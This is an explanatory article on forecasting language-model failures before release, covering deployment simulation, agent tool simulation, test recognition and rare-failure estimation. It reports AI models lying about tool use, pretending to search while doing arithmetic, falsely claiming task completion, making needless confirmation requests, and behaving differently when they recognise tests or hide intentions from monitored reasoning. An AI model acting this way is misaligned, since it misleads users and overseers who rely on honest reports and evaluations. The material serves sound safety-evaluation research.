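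A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Repeated runs won't reveal this if the model behaves consistently in each setting, and version checks won't either, because the model hasn't changed. The operator can write tests in the style of live traffic, or compare outputs on test prompts with those on similar live prompts. If the model refuses 5% of requests in tests but only 1% of similar requests in real use, something in the tests probably affects it. Replaying real conversations makes tests more realistic, although the model may recognise some of these as tests too. The safest check is to label a random sample of live cases, chosen after the model has answered.

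## Forecasting a language model's failures from earlier conversations

A developer can use people's conversations with its old language model to forecast the new model's failures before there are any live answers to sample and label. OpenAI replays these conversations with the new model before release and counts the failures, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

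### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers add to their list. For each kind on the list, they write fixed instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows that misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

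Let $p(x)$ be the old mix of conversations, $p'(x)$ the mix after release, and $e'(x)$ the new model's local error. The forecast and the true failure rate are then

$$\hat R = \sum_x p(x)\,e'(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R' = \sum_x p'(x)\,e'(x).$$

Importance weighting updates the mix of inputs but keeps the old errors, whereas replaying earlier conversations keeps the old inputs and measures the new model's errors directly. A forecast from replay therefore doesn't depend on the old and new models behaving alike, but it does assume that people will keep asking similar things. If the new model attracts more programmers and misbehaves more often in coding conversations than in others, the forecast will be too low.

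The method simulates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In real use, the new model's own replies would influence what the user says next. Simulating several turns in preliminary experiments didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The study included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

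The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. In one of these, calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first was that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The second was based on failure rates on challenging prompts, a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1, for example, produced hateful content on 15.9% of the challenging prompts for that category but in 0.038% of ordinary replies. OpenAI warns that error rates on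 its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. The researchers therefore used earlier releases to convert these rates into forecasts for ordinary use.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
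| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common. Calculator hacking more than tripled, but the simulation had forecast that it would nearly disappear, an underestimate by a factor of 21.

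Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would rank them roughly correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates.

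The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. For harmful content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive releases. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts for 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts couldn't indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right for 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts for 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts for 16 of 27.

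### The claim that failed

Before they looked at GPT-5.4's real failure rates, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the claim that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. For rare failures, the score of a forecast $p$ minus the score of a baseline $b$ is approximately

$$p - b + q\,\ln\frac{b}{p},$$

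where $q$ is the observed rate. A negative difference favours the forecast. For calculator hacking, it is 1.7 − 11.0 + 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7), or about +56 per 100,000 replies, which is a heavy loss for the simulation.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results didn't support the claim (p = 0.66). This average depends heavily on a few common failures. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and gained almost as much on lying about tools. Without the fabricated-facts category, its average would have been better than that of repeating old rates. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the simulation or repeating old rates is the better method.

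OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of them, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did. But this selection favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11. Nobody knows before release which categories' rates will change this much.

The researchers registered a second claim, that the simulation would beat the challenging prompts, and it did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). However, they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation. After GPT-5.4's release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

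OpenAI's own staff developed this method, tested it on data that outsiders can't see, and chose the categories. They also published the failed claim and corrected an error that had made the simulation look better than it was. But comparing the forecasts with later measurements can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose a failure occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies, but the grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. The forecast and the later measurement would then agree on 12 per 100,000, six times the true rate. The graders for dishonest behaviour also read the model's written reasoning, so they would miss more failures if future models' intentions no longer appeared in that reasoning.

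### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people start different conversations after the release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Let $r_{live}$ be the real failure rate, $r_{new}$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and $r_{old}$ the rate when it replays those of GPT-5.2. Then

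$$\frac{r_{live}}{r_{old}} = \frac{r_{live}}{r_{new}} \times \frac{r_{new}}{r_{old}}.$$

The ratio on the left is the total error of the forecast. On the right, $r_{live}/r_{new}$ compares real and simulated replies to the same kinds of conversation, so it measures the mismatch between the real and simulated environments. The other ratio, $r_{new}/r_{old}$, measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two can cancel and make the forecast exactly right by luck, as happens if the simulated environment halves the failure rate while the older conversations double it.

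The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, a difference they have since fixed. Calculator hacking requires a working browser tool, so the software difference plausibly affected it more than most failures.

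A developer can measure the environment's effect before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, a replay of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 failures per 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in real use, so the simulation underestimated the rate by a third. Multiplying the old real rate by the simulated change gives a corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6 = 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual rate of 110.

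The age of the conversations matters too. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January 2026, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's failures from 12 to 26 March. The failure rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came with new releases. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt. The researchers conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

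### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model use the real tools, since it might delete files or leak data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulator could read the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of the task, and a database of earlier tool responses. It also had read-only access to some network services.

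To check whether the result was realistic, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated ending to the same task. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Simulated endings that a judge can't tell from real ones can still have a different failure rate, but when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes them as "just about, within error bars".

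The company has continued to use simulation for agents. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

### Can the model recognise a replayed conversation?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a forecast is more credible if the model treats replayed conversations like real ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about an alignment test or about how someone might check or grade its work.

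| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Traditional alignment tests | 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 62% to 76% |
| Traditional capability tests | 99% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

GPT-5.2 recognised the traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were often about homework or came from users trying out the model's abilities.

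The model mentioned alignment tests less often in replayed conversations than in real ones. A comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect that it is being tested. A simulation without realistic tools may produce fewer of these surprises, which could explain the difference.

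This comparison used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model started, and it might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The published recognition rates don't cover this case.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether the public WildChat dataset could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main study, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

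Forecasts from WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still informative. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure. Testing with WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. This is encouraging because the models in the original conversations were much older and did not do this.

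The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have completed a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error factor of 3.6 they give for all eight categories of dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour, which include these six. A few extreme cases may have inflated the larger figure. But it makes sense that WildChat would be a poor guide to agents' behaviour, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

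Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Forecasting without it raised the average error factor for these eight categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk situations, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll offer the cautious explanation that both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts. Another possibility is that WildChat prompts predict dangerous behaviour surprisingly well. Unlike the forecasts for OpenAI's own models, neither ranking can be checked against a record of real failures.

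### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations and finds no case of a particular failure. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{100{,}000}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{100{,}000}.$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per 100,000. A service that sends 100 million replies a day could still produce 3,000 such failures daily. To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the developer would have to replay 30 million conversations without finding a failure.

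OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This would help only if some of the sampled conversations can trigger the failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the probability that one run of the prompt leads to the harmful behaviour. This is the prompt's local error for that behaviour. Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, so nearly all the risk can come from the few prompts with the highest ones.

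Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The researchers assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that depend on the model and the behaviour. They estimate the constants from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in their sample, then calculate $Q(n)$ for a much larger number of prompts. Statistical theory about extreme values makes this form plausible, but it has to be checked against data.

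For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% above one in a thousand. The natural logarithm of the threshold halves from −13.8 to −6.9 between the top 1 in 100 prompts and the top 1 in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the highest elicitation probability should be about 3% among 10,000 prompts and about 18% among 100,000. The developer can therefore predict a serious failure without having seen a harmful answer.

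Even without such a prompt, small risks add up. If the elicitation probabilities of $n$ prompts are $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and each prompt runs once, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time.

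In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less compute than generating many answers. This method misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated between 100 and 500 answers to each prompt and looked for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half.

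The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, not the kind, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest prompts in the sample are typical of the even riskier ones that the sample missed. A hidden trigger breaks this assumption, because the failures it causes can't be predicted from prompts without the trigger.

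Generating hundreds of answers per prompt also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed by applying importance weights to answers instead of inputs. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in the original and 10% in the unsafe version. Among 100 answers from the unsafe version, about ten will be this one, and each gets a weight of 0.00001. The estimated probability is 10 × 0.00001/100, or one in a million. The original model would have to generate about a million answers to produce this one once. The developer still needs to know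 which prompts to test.

### Monitoring prompts that nobody may read

These forecasts all depend on future prompts resembling the old ones, and privacy rules often prevent a company's staff from reading the prompts to check. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft deals with this problem in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Its system is called ProxyDrift. A language model inside the protected environment describes each request in 17 ways, such as its purpose, subject, tone and urgency, and software adds four simple facts, including the request's language and length. Only these 21 descriptors leave the protected environment.

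ProxyDrift compares the descriptors of real requests with those of the requests in a test set. For each descriptor, let $d$ be a distance between the two distributions that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The system also shuffles the test set's shares among the possible values many times and calculates the average distance $\bar d$ after shuffling. The alignment score is

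$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\bar d}\right).$$

With a distance of 0.3 and a shuffled average of 0.5, the score is 0.4. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to descriptors that experts consider important and less to those that mostly repeat information from other descriptors.

A test set for Excel file creation that Microsoft staff wrote by hand scored only 0.28 against a week of real requests from April 2026. Levit and colleagues then generated artificial requests with the same mix of descriptors as the real ones, and these scored 0.92. A high score was expected because the score compares the distributions they had matched. A version that matched each descriptor separately, ignoring how descriptors occur together, still scored 0.90. Like separate tests on each feature, the score is therefore barely affected by changes in combinations.

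A language model rated the Excel agent's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old test set but 3.71 on the artificial one. The old set probably overstated the agent's accuracy for typical users. Differences between artificial and real requests could also explain some of the gap, since a language model given the signs to look for could tell the two kinds of requests apart 65% of the time.

To test whether the descriptors were related to failures, the researchers compared them with 5,293 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users. Seven of the 21 descriptors had a stable relation to the ratings, including the request's sentiment, purpose, subject and length. But even the best descriptor removed less than 3% of the uncertainty about whether a user would be satisfied.

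Some individual values were more useful. About 27% of all ratings were positive, but the share was 51% for requests for summaries and only 7% for requests that expressed frustration. (Elsewhere the paper gives the overall share as 70.5%, apparently because it swaps the figures for two datasets.) Frustration may often result from an earlier bad answer, so it can be a sign of a past failure without showing which kinds of request cause failures. The ratings also come only from users who chose to click, and those users may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

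In a separate case, Levit and colleagues used such descriptors to look for the cause of bad answers about Excel files. Of 2,346 rated questions, 29.5% had a negative rating. The share appeared somewhat higher for questions that depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting, although none of the four differences was statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level. The differences still helped the engineers narrow their search. The software that converted spreadsheets into text for the model had been leaving out formulas and other details to save space.

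After the engineers restored some of these details, the researchers re-examined five failed questions of each kind. The new answers were satisfactory for three questions about formulas, two about filters, two about formatting, and one about charts. These samples are tiny, but accuracy also rose by 17 to 56 percentage points on similar questions from public tests.
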